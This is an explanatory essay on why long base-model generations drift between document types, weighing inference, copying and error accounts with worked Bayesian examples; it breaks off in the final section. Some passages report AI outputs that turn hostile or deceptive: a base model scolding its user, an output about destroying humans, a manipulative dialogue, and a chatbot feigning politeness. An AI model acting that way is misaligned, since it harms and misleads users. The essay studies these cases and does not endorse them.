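# Genre shifts and document-boundary crossings in long base-model generations

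## Base models and the ways a long generation changes kind

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of collected text, with no later training as an assistant. When it writes thousands of words, the text often changes from one kind of writing to another. A short story may stop and be followed by readers' comments on it, or the narrator may drop the tale and start talking as its author. Sometimes the story ends and an unrelated page follows, such as a boiler manual. Nobody asked for these changes, and the new text can be perfectly fluent, but the stretches read like parts of different documents.

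Researchers who generate long texts regularly run into something like this. For *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček gave 13 models the first 500 words of each of 500 English texts and collected the continuations. They report that longer outputs typically fail by drifting from the topic, style or even language of the opening, or by getting stuck repeating a sentence or paragraph. This drift covers more than a change of document, and most of the models were assistants, so the corpus can't be used to estimate how often a base model turns a story into something else. It does show that drift is ordinary behaviour and doesn't require an unusual prompt.

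### Writing one token at a time

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while a German example in the book needs 27 tokens for 12 words. In the book's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

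A predictor of this sort generates text in a loop. Software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model. If the draw was "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A few thousand repetitions produce a long text called a rollout. The loop never deletes a token, and generated tokens count as context exactly as the human-written opening does. A stray sentence on page three therefore affects page four as much as it would if a person had written it.

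Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the draws are. The model's raw output is a score s(w) for each token w, and a University of Washington lecture on large language models (2026) gives the rule that turns scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens w′.

At T = 1 the rule gives the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the tokens that were already likely. In the textbook's example, T = 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cut that of "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Lowering the temperature therefore lowers the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Another common setting, nucleus sampling or top-p, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the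 total probability.

Sampling settings matter when studying shifts. Milička and colleagues saw drift mainly at temperature 1 and loops at temperature 0. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), a study of 8,000 machine-written stories, kept both temperature and top-p at 1 so that sampling settings would not affect the results. It also generated its stories chapter by chapter, with a fresh prompt for each that a plain base-model rollout would not have, because many models still have difficulty sustaining a long narrative in one generation.

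Longer generations are also more likely to contain a change of kind, because each additional token is another chance for one to start. Suppose that chance were one in 5,000 per token, a figure chosen only for illustration. A 500-token passage would then contain at least one change about 10% of the time, and a 10,000-token rollout about 86% of the time.

The context window is the longest stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. Windows used to be short. The base model davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2023, had room for 2,049 tokens, and the 500-word openings that Milička and colleagues supplied took up about 670 of them. They say that still earlier models strayed unpredictably from the opening because it fell out of their small windows. Current windows hold tens or hundreds of thousands of words. When a current model abandons a story after three thousand words, the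 opening is normally still in its context, so forgetting is a poor explanation.

### Base models and assistants

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining, the first phase of training, as practice on the beginnings of documents. The model gets the start of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model. Its training score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next in the collected text, not on whether it finished a plot or pleased the person who typed the first line. If comments often follow stories in that text, a model that predicts well will give comments some probability at the end of a story.

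Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, makes the same point about instructions: pretraining doesn't specifically reward satisfying a request or respecting every constraint in it. A base model may well answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, because question-and-answer text is common and usually continues that way. A question without that frame may not get an answer. Aalto University's course text *Instruction tuning and RLHF* notes that a base model might respond to a question with more questions like it. This is a plausible continuation because lists of questions are normal documents. In the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, the base and assistant versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, receive the same message from somebody who feels overwhelmed at work and wants advice. The base version continues the text. The series adds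 that the model "isn't broken", since its training taught it only to continue text.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model so that the assistant's replies are more helpful and accurate. A cruder method changes only the prompt. Marks and colleagues describe an early case in which fourteen sample conversations preceded the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most probable continuation.

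Milička and colleagues could give base models half a story with no instruction, but they had to tell assistants to continue it, because assistants otherwise tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions in it. A base model continues the story at first but leaves it at some point. Difficulty matching the style of a genre is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the same researchers found in a separate comparison across genres that base models generally matched the style of human texts better than instruction-trained models did.

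### Four kinds of change

Document type means the kind of text a passage belongs to, such as a novel, forum thread, review or manual. The four invented examples below start from the same sentence of a story and leave the story in different ways.

In a boundary crossing, the model emits an end-of-text marker and goes on with a new document. The marker is a special token that separates one training document from the next, and models meet it in the middle of their training sequences because developers often join several documents into one sequence, a practice called packing. Most software stops generating when the marker appears. If the loop keeps running, something like this can follow:

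> *Invented example: boundary crossing*
> She set the lamp in the window and waited for the boat.
> (Here the model emits the end-of-text marker.)
> Before you service the boiler, check that the pressure gauge reads between 1 and 1.5 bar.

The boiler text owes nothing to the story. A comment thread is different, since it depends on the story and usually refers back to it:

> *Invented example: a story becomes a comment thread*
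> She set the lamp in the window and waited for the boat. THE END
> 14 comments, newest first
> Cried at my desk, thanks a lot. Is there going to be a part two?

A genre shift is a change of document type within a rollout, with no end-of-text marker in between. When a story is followed by comments on it, for example, the text changes from fiction to remarks about fiction, and from one writer to several. A reader might not notice the break, because on a web page the comments would appear below the story.

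Authorial comment is text in which the supposed writer of a story speaks about the story from outside it:

> *Invented example: authorial comment*
> She set the lamp in the window and waited for the boat.
> Sorry this chapter is so short! I had exams all week, and honestly I still haven't decided whether the boat comes back.

Whether authorial comment is also a genre shift depends on what kind of document one takes the text to be. Authors' notes are a normal part of a fan-fiction page, but they would be an intrusion in a printed novel unless the novelist was using them as a device. Any story implies an author, and in authorial comment that author speaks directly. Marks and colleagues show a base model finishing a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. They note that continuing the story requires modeling both characters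 and its implicit author.

The last kind is a switch of narrator or point of view:

> *Invented example of a switch of narrator*
> She set the lamp in the window and waited for the boat.
> I saw the light from the water and told the men to stop rowing.

When the narrator changes partway through a generated story, the text is still a story, and arguably a good one. Many published novels change narrator between chapters, so a switch alone doesn't show that the document type has changed or that anything has gone wrong. Switches in a rollout are interesting because they sometimes come mid-scene, without the signals a human novelist would normally give.

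### Loops and contradictions

Repetition loops and contradictions can resemble a change of document type, but neither is one. Davinci-002 tended to repeat whole sentences, and one of Google's Gemini models fell into repeating the word for "against" in the Czech half of the corpus that Milička and colleagues built. If anything, a loop keeps the text from changing enough. A contradiction doesn't change the document type either: a story in which a character dies in chapter two and is alive in chapter five is still a story. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* dropped some models from its trials for cutting stories short, repeating themselves or switching language unintentionally, and none of those faults is in itself a move to another kind of document.

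A contradiction or a loop in a long generation can lead to a genre shift. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022), reports on experiments with GPT-3 by a pseudonymous researcher, Janus. In one sort of case, a character in a Victorian story takes out a cell phone. This contradicts the setting, but the continuation has to follow from a text in which Victorians own phones, and Alexander describes the characters starting to discuss whether their world is a dream or a simulation. In another case, the model was writing software documentation and got stuck in a loop, repeating the word "and" line after line. It then shifted genre, producing a sentence that announced an essay about how to use GPT-2, an earlier model known for getting stuck in the same way.

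Alexander also describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had rewarded for cheerful text. It steered everything towards wedding parties, once by printing a row of asterisks and starting a new chapter at a wedding. This example belongs in neither group, because the model was no longer a base model and a new chapter is still part of the same story.

### Guessing what a document is

A reader opens a book with no cover in the middle and finds a first-person description of a childhood summer by a lake. The page could come from a novel or a memoir. A memoir is more likely to go on to mention a real town or include a photograph, while a novel is more likely to describe the discovery of a body in the lake. The type of book is a latent variable, an unobserved fact that helps to predict the text.

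If the book is shelved in the fiction section, the reader knows before opening it that it is more likely to be a novel than a memoir. The probabilities that the reader gives to each type before reading are the prior. The page then adds evidence. A date and a surname that match a known politician would push the reader towards memoir, perhaps far enough to outweigh the shelf. The probabilities after reading are the posterior, and they keep changing as the reader continues. The reader may never become certain, and can be nearly sure the book is a novel while still giving memoir a small probability.

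In the middle of a rollout, a base model has only the preceding text to indicate what kind of document it is continuing, and it has generated most of that text itself by random sampling, one token at a time. Three explanations of the shifts start from this situation, and more than one could be true of the same rollout.

The inference explanation is that the model's next-token probabilities reflect a posterior over document types. On this account, the text changes kind when that posterior shifts or when a sampled token settles an open question.

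The copying explanation is that shifts reproduce how people assembled the training text, which often joined a story to comments, notes or an unrelated document.

The error explanation is that small faults in the sampled tokens accumulate, because each new token depends on the ones before it, until the text is no longer the kind of document it began as.

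## The view that the model is working out which document it is in

The inference explanation grew out of long sessions with GPT-3. Researchers at the time mostly tested the model on short questions with correct answers. Janus let it run, sometimes for hundreds of pages, and in 2022 published an essay arguing that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) call this a natural view of such a model. They summarize it as the view that the model can play any character in its training data but is not itself any of those characters.

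### A rule for continuing text

Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student, not to physics. The model is likewise a fixed rule for continuing text. Janus uses the term "simulacra" for what appears when the rule runs, such as characters, narrators, forum users and the implied author of a story.

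Suppose a story breaks off and its author apologises for a short chapter. On Janus's account, the model is a rule that has been continuing a page with a story on it, and such pages sometimes contain apologies. The model was never a storyteller, so the shift doesn't have to be explained as a storyteller abandoning its work. The rule can stay the same when the scene changes and one character replaces another.

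The rule is sensitive to kinds of document because of how training scores it. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that 70% of passages like the current one continue with dialogue and 30% with an author's note. A model that assigns 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. Assigning 90% and 10% raises the average to 0.76.

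Information about where a text came from improves those proportions. A model that responds to signs of fan fiction, for example, will predict authors' notes better and have a lower penalty. A text's date, author and site can all help in the same way. Janus concludes that training aims at ideal Bayesian inference, with the collected text supplying the prior. A finite model may fall short of that aim, and Janus makes the thesis conditional on the model having absorbed its training objective.

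In a rollout, the rule also counts the model's own samples as evidence about the document. Janus points out that a couple of pages leave open most facts about the situation behind them. Sampling fills in those facts as they come up, and each one then constrains what follows. Consistent with this, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models given an open-ended prompt had largely settled on a topic before the first token of the answer, while pretrained models had not. A few early samples may therefore heavily influence where a base model's text ends up.

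### The phone and the loop

The two GPT-3 cases in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* show how the inference is supposed to work. Few authors would put a cell phone in a Victorian story by accident and leave it in, but some do it on purpose, in dream sequences or stories about simulated worlds. Somebody in those stories usually remarks on the anomaly, so a character in the generated text does too. This makes the text look even more like that sort of story, and makes further talk about the nature of the world likely. Alexander considers every step predictable, although the end result is "pretty weird".

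Some invented figures show how strong the effect of one word can be. Say that before the phone appears, the text has a 98% chance of being ordinary historical fiction and a 2% chance of being a story that plays with reality. Say also that a phone turns up on one page in 100,000 of ordinary historical fiction and on one page in 100 of the reality-bending kind. The two routes to a phone on the next page then have these probabilities:

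ordinary historical fiction: 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0000098

reality-bending story: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

Once the phone is there, the chance that the story is reality-bending is 0.0002 / 0.0002098, or about 95%.

Alexander describes the phone as a mistake by GPT-3. It may have been, but by the same figures, about 95% of phones would come from the small chance that the story was never ordinary historical fiction. A phone drawn for that reason settles a question the earlier text had left open, so it isn't an error. The finished story looks the same either way, which is one reason why samples alone are a poor way to tell the inference explanation from the error explanation.

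A similar explanation applies to the loop. GPT-3's training text included web discussions of GPT-2, and Alexander argues that many of the repetitive passages in that text were faulty GPT-2 samples that people had posted to discuss. A page full of repetition is therefore quite likely to be about language models, and the text after the repetition is likely to be commentary. He reports that GPT-3 sometimes ended a loop with a sentence describing the text as the output of a language model. The sentence about GPT-2 that followed the column of "and"s is a variant of this.

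This is less uncanny than it sounds. GPT-3 produced the sentence, but the sentence names GPT-2, as a model would if it were drawing on old web discussions rather than self-knowledge. The loop also followed the line "Then for the two next continuities the computer went:". That line had already introduced the text as computer output, so a person who had never seen a language model loop could have guessed the subject.

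The inference explanation doesn't require the model to recognise its own writing. People write pages discussing GPT-2, and a loop is evidence of such a page whoever or whatever produced the loop. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested something close to self-recognition by measuring a model's entropy as it read answers to 20 prompts, some of them its own and some from other models. Assistant models had lower entropy on their own answers. The base versions of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, and Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap, although the answers counted as the Llama base model's own came from its assistant version. A base model could perhaps register its own output without any change in entropy, and short answers are very different from a rollout of many pages.

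### Samples that somebody chose

All of these cases come from a person who was looking for interesting text. Loom, the tool that Janus built for writing with GPT-3, displays a text as a branching tree and lets the user pick which continuation to keep. The longest example in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* is an imitation chapter of a Harry Potter fan fiction, in which a professor describes magical books whose characters are self-aware only on the page. Alexander calls this example a "rigged demo" because Janus spent a long time choosing branches and then picked a favourite result, and Alexander quoted the best parts of it.

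The effect of such choices compounds quickly. In later work Janus typically generated four continuations of 100 tokens at a time. Picking one of four can make a particular continuation at most four times as likely as it would be under the model alone. A text of 3,000 tokens involves 30 picks, which can make the whole text up to 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times as likely. A curated text can therefore consist entirely of the model's words and still be one that unassisted sampling would almost never produce. Texts written in Loom tend to start describing themselves and Loom, and Janus partly concedes the point by saying that selection often favors turns like these.

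Selection alone isn't enough reason to dismiss the phone case, because Alexander claims that characters question their world most often after the model has made a mistake. This would be easy to check. One could take 500 Victorian openings, add a sentence with a cell phone to half of them and a sentence with a pocket watch to the rest, keep every continuation the model writes, and count the conversations about dreams and simulations. Neither Alexander nor Janus gives such a count, so it remains unclear how many phones appeared without any character commenting on them.

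### The GPT-4 base model

In 2023 Janus posted impressions of the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let only a few outsiders try. Earlier base models had tended to work an inconsistency into a stranger story, as GPT-3 did with the phone. The GPT-4 base model did this far less. When the text became slightly incoherent and nothing in the story explained it, the model commonly generated a passage scolding the user for letting it produce such gibberish, followed by an end-of-text marker. Janus had seen this several times. In other sessions the text turned into warnings that the user was playing with cursed technology.

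Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that a better predictor ought to behave like this. A more capable model trained on more text would have sharper priors, so a small oddity in a prompt would move its posterior further. It would treat a muddled paragraph that an earlier model ignored as a clue, since competent authors rarely write one by accident. Gwern added that an ideal learner with very informative priors can look reckless to an observer because it commits to a conclusion after only a few observations. Janus's notes describe similar behavior in the GPT-4 base model. Once it had settled on an interpretation of a prompt, adding contrary material often failed to change that interpretation, which was often right on inspection.

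Sharper priors explain the sensitivity, but they don't by themselves explain the scolding. We also have to assume that garbled text that somebody has kept online is often followed by a complaint about it, and that little follows the complaint. This is plausible, but neither Janus nor Gwern gives figures for it.

Gwern suggested that training text with less nonsense in it would sharpen the model's priors. Such text would also give the model less practice at continuing nonsense, so the same behaviour might simply reflect poor predictions after a garbled paragraph. Either explanation could account for odd behaviour after incoherent text, but if the model is inferring which document it is in, that behaviour should resemble something people write. A rebuke is slight evidence for inference because people do write rebukes in response to incoherent text.

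All this is weak evidence. Janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the outputs, so readers couldn't examine them. Janus said only two of the sessions had been deep and open-ended. The comparison with earlier models rests on one experienced user's memory of how they behaved.

### Guessing the author

If a base model uses facts about a text's origin to predict the next token, it should be able to name the author when the next token is a name. Janus later tested this with two comments from the same online discussion, one by Gwern and one by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Janus added the words "- comment by" after each comment and recorded the probabilities for the next token. The table gives the probability of the token that begins each commenter's name, for the GPT-4 base model and for the weaker davinci-002, which has the same training cutoff.

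| Name | Comment shown | davinci-002 | GPT-4 base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Gwern's | 1.28% | 84.6% |
| Gwern | Barnes's | 0.31% | 2.4% |
| Beth | Barnes's | 0.010% | 5.9% |
| Beth | Gwern's | 0.003% | 0.005% |

The GPT-4 base model assigned about 92% probability to Gwern as the author of Gwern's own comment, counting a second spelling of the name. Compared with davinci-002, GPT-4 assigned the correct name about 66 times the probability for Gwern and about 576 times for Barnes. These are log-probability gains of 4.2 and 6.4 nats (natural-log units).

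Those factors slightly overstate the point, because one model might produce a name more readily than another regardless of the text it has read. Comparing the two comments within one model removes that problem. In davinci-002, each name was about four times as likely after its owner's comment as after the other person's. In the GPT-4 base model, Gwern's name was 35 times as likely and Barnes's about 1,100 times. So both models extracted some information about the author, and the stronger one extracted much more. The 2.4% for Gwern after Barnes's comment seems to reflect a prior, since Gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments on that forum and was a reasonable guess for almost any comment there about language models.

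Two comments are a tiny sample, and their subject alone would have narrowed down the likely authors. Barnes's name was also only the fourth most likely token after her comment. But this is better evidence than the stories, because nobody picked among branches and the right answers were known beforehand, so the test could have failed.

When Janus supplied only a little text, the GPT-4 base model guessed that the author was a more typical person than Janus is, with a more conventional education and more conventional reasons for being interested in GPT. These errors mostly disappeared when it had more text. The model also tended to date the writing to 2020 or 2021. Someone reasoning from a prior would make the same kind of mistake, because they would assume the typical case when they had little evidence.

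A more recent test used an open base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, about to publish a new post, asked ten AI assistants who had written it. Two got it right and five named Scott Alexander. A reader then gave the post to the base model, followed by "Author:", and the model continued with "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". A couple of further samples also had extra i's. Dynomight guessed that they came from a subscription form that had once appeared on the blog with the name spelled that way. If so, the model inferred whose blog it was continuing and then copied the spelling from that form.

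By late 2026 there was also large-scale evidence, though from assistants rather than base models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single peer reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews by 3,342 people, though neither the reviews nor the names had ever been public. Success depended on how much of a writer's work the model had probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's AI had written a text. For unfamiliar systems, the models often named a well-known company, much like the typical person in Janus's account.

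These results leave little doubt that a single text contains enough evidence to infer a great deal about its origin, and that language models can use that evidence. But the results come from assistants that were told to name the author and had room to reason about the answer, not from a base model in the middle of a story, which only has to produce the next token.

### From author to document

One anecdote comes closer to a change of document. A user of the GPT-4 base model spent hours on a personal piece of writing, formatted it as a blog post and requested several continuations. One of them continued into a second post titled "ideas i endorse", which listed several unusual beliefs that the user held but thought the first post hadn't revealed. Blogs often have one post below another, and the second post's contents fitted the inferred author. But the list also included beliefs the user didn't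 share and left out AI, the user's main interest at the time. This was also only one of several continuations, and it was remembered because it was striking.

Open base models have produced similar hints. An experimenter sampled around 30 responses from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, released in 2025, using questions that researchers put to chatbots to look for misbehaviour. In one question, the user offered to grant the model a wish, whatever it took. Most of the responses read like a normal assistant's, but one continued into program code with comments about "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and a goal of destroying humans. The experimenter took this as a sign that the questions look like a test to a base model. This interpretation is reasonable because such tests are now a common subject on the web, but it rests on one output, which the experimenter said did not make much sense.

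Gwern's attempt at a dialogue with the GPT-4 base model shows how easy it is to explain a generation after the fact. The conversation, about an unpublished essay, became manipulative, and the model eventually generated an accusation that Gwern smelled like GPT-2. Gwern offered two explanations. Perhaps the text reflected the offence a person would take at being ordered about like a chatbot. Or perhaps language models write somewhat like Gwern, which would account for the remark about the smell. Each explanation describes a kind of text that could contain the accusation. If the conversation had stayed friendly, it would have been just as easy to explain it as an interview.

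The inference explanation needs to be tested on cases where it could turn out to be wrong, such as stories that give way to readers' comments. If a base model's stories turned into comment threads equally often whether they read like fan fiction or like printed novels, a posterior over document types would not explain those shifts, however well the model could infer who wrote the opening.

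## What exact inference over document types would predict

Someone who knew how common each type of document is, and how each type usually continues, could calculate the probability of every possible next token. No trained model does this perfectly, but the calculation shows how often rollouts would change document type if the inference explanation were exactly right, and when a visible change would involve no change in the posterior over document types.

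### The mixture formula

Let d stand for a document type and w for a possible next token. Then

P(w | text) = Σ P(w | text, d) × P(d | text), where the sum runs over all document types d.

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor, P(w | text, d), is the probability that w comes next if the document is of type d. The second, P(d | text), is the posterior probability of type d after the text so far. The prediction is therefore an average over types, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If a type has a posterior of 10% and its documents nearly always have a comment heading at this point, it adds nearly 10 percentage points to the probability of that heading.

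Once w is part of the text, Bayes' rule gives the new posterior:

P(d | text, w) = P(w | text, d) × P(d | text) / P(w | text).

Suppose the text so far is a story and only three document types are possible. The next line may or may not thank readers for their reviews. A line is several tokens long, but its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the same rule applies.

| Document type | Prior | Probability of the line | Prior × probability | Posterior after the line | Posterior after some other line |
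|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.027 | 0.7018 |
| Story with reader comments | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.963 | 0.2481 |
| Article quoting a story | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.000025 | 0.010 | 0.0501 |

The products add up to 0.002595, which is the overall probability of the line. Dividing as in the cell phone example raises the probability of a story with comments from 0.25 to about 0.96, because the line is 100 times as likely on a page with comments as in a story alone.

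Enough ordinary prose can also identify the document type. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study a simplified case in which each document has a topic, defined as a fixed set of word probabilities. They show that the posterior weight on a wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-probability advantage per token of the right topic over the wrong one. With an advantage of 0.05 per token, 200 tokens would favour the right topic by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

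After a few thousand words of a story, an exact predictor should assign almost no probability to the text being a boiler manual. But those words may give very little evidence about whether comments follow the story, because the story reads much the same either way. Most of the predictor's remaining uncertainty would therefore be about what comes after the story.

Small transformers can learn this calculation. In one comparison by Cagnetta and Christensen, transformers trained on 32 topics matched the exact weighted average, while those trained on 8,192 topics predicted each word roughly in proportion to how often it had already appeared in the document. The transformers switched to the exact calculation only when the training tokens outnumbered the parameters that define the topics. A model that still relies on word counts adapts to the current document, but has no stored types from which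 to predict that comments follow stories. Web text presumably contains enough comment pages for a large model to learn that type, though perhaps not enough examples of every rare type.

### One concept per document

Real documents have an order as well as a vocabulary. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out when inference succeeds for text with some order. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although ordinary text rarely lists facts this way.

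In their model of pretraining text, each document starts with a random draw of a latent concept, which stays the same until the document ends. The concept controls a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state produces a token and the next state depends only on the current one. In a Wikipedia biography, the hidden state might move from the person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation. All biographies of this form share a concept, even though the state changes within each one. The training text is a mixture of these models, one for each concept.

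Xie and colleagues then consider a prompt made of n short examples from the same concept, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. They prove that as n grows, the model's top prediction becomes the most likely answer under the right concept, and its error rate becomes the lowest that any predictor could achieve. In the proof, the posterior weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero relative to the right one. This requires the concepts to be different enough. For every wrong concept,

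KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > error from the joins between examples,

where KLⱼ is the right concept's average log-probability advantage on the jth of the k tokens in an example. The joins work against the inference because few biographies jump from "German" to somebody else's name. Longer examples provide more evidence per join. When the condition fails, the error still falls as the examples get longer, under some extra assumptions.

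The proof assumes that the right concept is one of those behind the training text, and that the prior gives every concept some weight. Under the right concept, any hidden state must have some chance of following any other, so an odd join is improbable but never impossible. The delimiter must not point strongly to one concept, and each example must start in much the same way as text that normally follows a delimiter. The model must also match the distribution of its training text exactly.

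The theorem shows that a model can recover a concept from a prompt that a person has put together. It doesn't cover what happens when the model writes the next 10,000 tokens itself. The setup is more useful here. In it, a web page with a story followed by comments can have a single concept throughout, while the hidden state moves from the story to the comments.

Exact fit is the hardest assumption to accept. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic text with five concepts, and the results matched much of the theory. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, and in-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept. But models that fitted the text equally well were not equally good at inference. On text with a 50-word vocabulary, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a validation loss of 1.33, but their accuracies were 81% and 85%. An LSTM,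 an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%.

This is possible because training penalises errors in proportion to how often they come up. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prove that in Xie and colleagues' own setting, a predictor can be arbitrarily close to the training distribution and still give the wrong answer to a sufficiently long prompt. Such prompts are so improbable that mistakes on them add almost nothing to the loss. Stories with comments are common on the web, so a model that predicted them badly would have a higher training loss. A Victorian story with a cell phone in it is much rarer, so a low overall loss doesn't guarantee that a model handles it as exact inference would.

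### Why there is no average drift

Suppose that a model's probabilities follow the mixture formula exactly and that it samples its own text at temperature 1. The posterior for each document type is then a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next token equals its value now. In the example, the line of thanks appears with probability 0.002595 and takes the posterior for a story with comments to 0.9634. Some other line appears with probability 0.997405 and leaves the posterior at 0.2481. The average is

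0.002595 × 0.9634 + 0.997405 × 0.2481 ≈ 0.25,

which is where it started. To prove this in general, multiply the probability of each possible token by the posterior that would follow it, and add up over all tokens w:

Σ P(w | text) × P(d | text, w) = Σ P(w | text, d) × P(d | text) = P(d | text).

The first step substitutes Bayes' rule. The rule's denominator, P(w | text), cancels because it is also the probability of drawing w. The second step holds because the probabilities of all tokens under type d add up to 1. The LessWrong wiki page *Conservation of expected evidence* gives the same argument for a single yes-or-no observation. A small chance of strong evidence for a hypothesis must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence against it.

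Sampling from the mixture one token at a time gives every text the same probability as picking a document type from the current posterior and then writing the rest of the document in that type. Rollouts should therefore resemble real documents with the same opening. If 25% of pages that open this way have reader comments, 25% of rollouts should too, provided they run to the end of the page. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) describes a statistical method based on this idea. The method samples many long continuations and computes the quantity of interest from each, and the distribution of the results is the predictor's implicit posterior.

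Details that a model makes up during a rollout are good evidence about the document, because there is no document apart from the one the rollout produces. The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that when a model updates on such details, it can only become more confused about reality. This is correct about reality. If a rollout gives a town an invented mayor, the name is no evidence about who runs the town.

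The martingale property also means that rollouts under exact inference need not drift one way, contrary to a popular argument. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay about misbehaving chatbots, considers a chatbot that starts as a mixture of a polite character and a rude one pretending to be polite. A single rude remark rules out the polite character for good, while a polite remark is compatible with both, so the essay concludes that a long enough conversation will end with the rude character in charge. But if the pretender sometimes slips, each polite remark slightly lowers the pretender's probability, and these small decreases balance the chance of a sudden jump. If the pretender never slips, polite remarks are no evidence either way and the posterior doesn't change.

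The essay is right that the jumps and the losses look very different. Suppose the probabilities in the table apply afresh to each of 100 lines. A line of thanks appears in about 17% of rollouts, and at that point the posterior for a story with comments averages about 94%. In the other 83%, the posterior falls slowly to about 11%. The overall average is still 25%, but someone who noticed only the jumps would think stories drift towards comment threads.

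The same mistake can arise from selecting rollouts by how they end. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* gives the example of a die with a 10% chance of being loaded. If the die is loaded, the average posterior for "loaded" after one throw is slightly above 10%. Likewise, if we collected only the rollouts that ended in comments, the posterior for comments would tend to rise over the course of those rollouts. The average posterior stays constant only across all rollouts from the opening, including those that don't end in comments.

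Exact inference also limits how much a posterior can swing back and forth. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) gives a test of whether beliefs follow Bayes' rule: their expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If p starts at 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.1875, so the expected total of the squared changes can't exceed that, however long the rollout runs. A swing from 10% to 90% adds 0.64, so exact inference allows fewer than 0.3 such swings per rollout on average. A posterior that went from story to comment page and back several times in a typical rollout couldn't be an exact posterior over a fixed type.

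None of this makes next-token probabilities themselves a martingale. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) state a version of the property for data whose order doesn't matter. In a drug trial, for example, the prediction for the next patient must equal the prediction for any later one. Order does matter in a story, so "THE END" is much more likely after 5,000 words than after five. Falck and colleagues found violations in real models, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found an early drift that later settled. Neither group tested document types.

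### Lower temperatures

Below temperature 1, the cancellation in the proof fails. The denominator of Bayes' rule is still P(w | text), but the software draws w with probability proportional to P(w | text)^(1/T). If we treat the line of thanks as a single draw, setting T = 0.5 cuts its chance from about 1 in 385 to about 1 in 148,000. The posterior for a story with comments still slips to 0.2481 when the line doesn't appear, but the upward jumps that would offset this almost never happen. The posterior therefore drifts downwards even though every update is correct. Nucleus sampling can have the same effect because it may exclude a rare continuation altogether.

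But low temperature doesn't always favour the plain story. Suppose a story has just ended, and at temperature 1 the end-of-text marker has a probability of 40% and three different comment headings have 20% each, so comments are more likely overall. At T = 0.5, the marker rises to 57% because it is the most likely single token. Now suppose all three headings begin with the same line break. The line break then has a probability of 60%, which rises to 69% at T = 0.5, so comments become more likely instead. The documents are equally probable in both cases, and only their division into tokens differs.

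*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) attributes this problem to low-temperature sampling rescaling each step separately, ignoring the text that each token leads to. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. If the software sharpened whole texts in the example, the marker would have a probability of 57% whether or not the headings shared a line break. A count of shifts at low temperature therefore doesn't reliably reflect the model's own probabilities, and it isn't obvious whether to correct the count up or down.

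### When the text still changes kind

Exact inference still produces visible shifts, some of them because the opening was ambiguous about the document type. With the priors in the table, one rollout in 20 should turn out to be an article that quotes a story, in which the narrative stops and a critic starts to discuss it. This shift resolves the ambiguity in the opening, although it looks like a sudden break.

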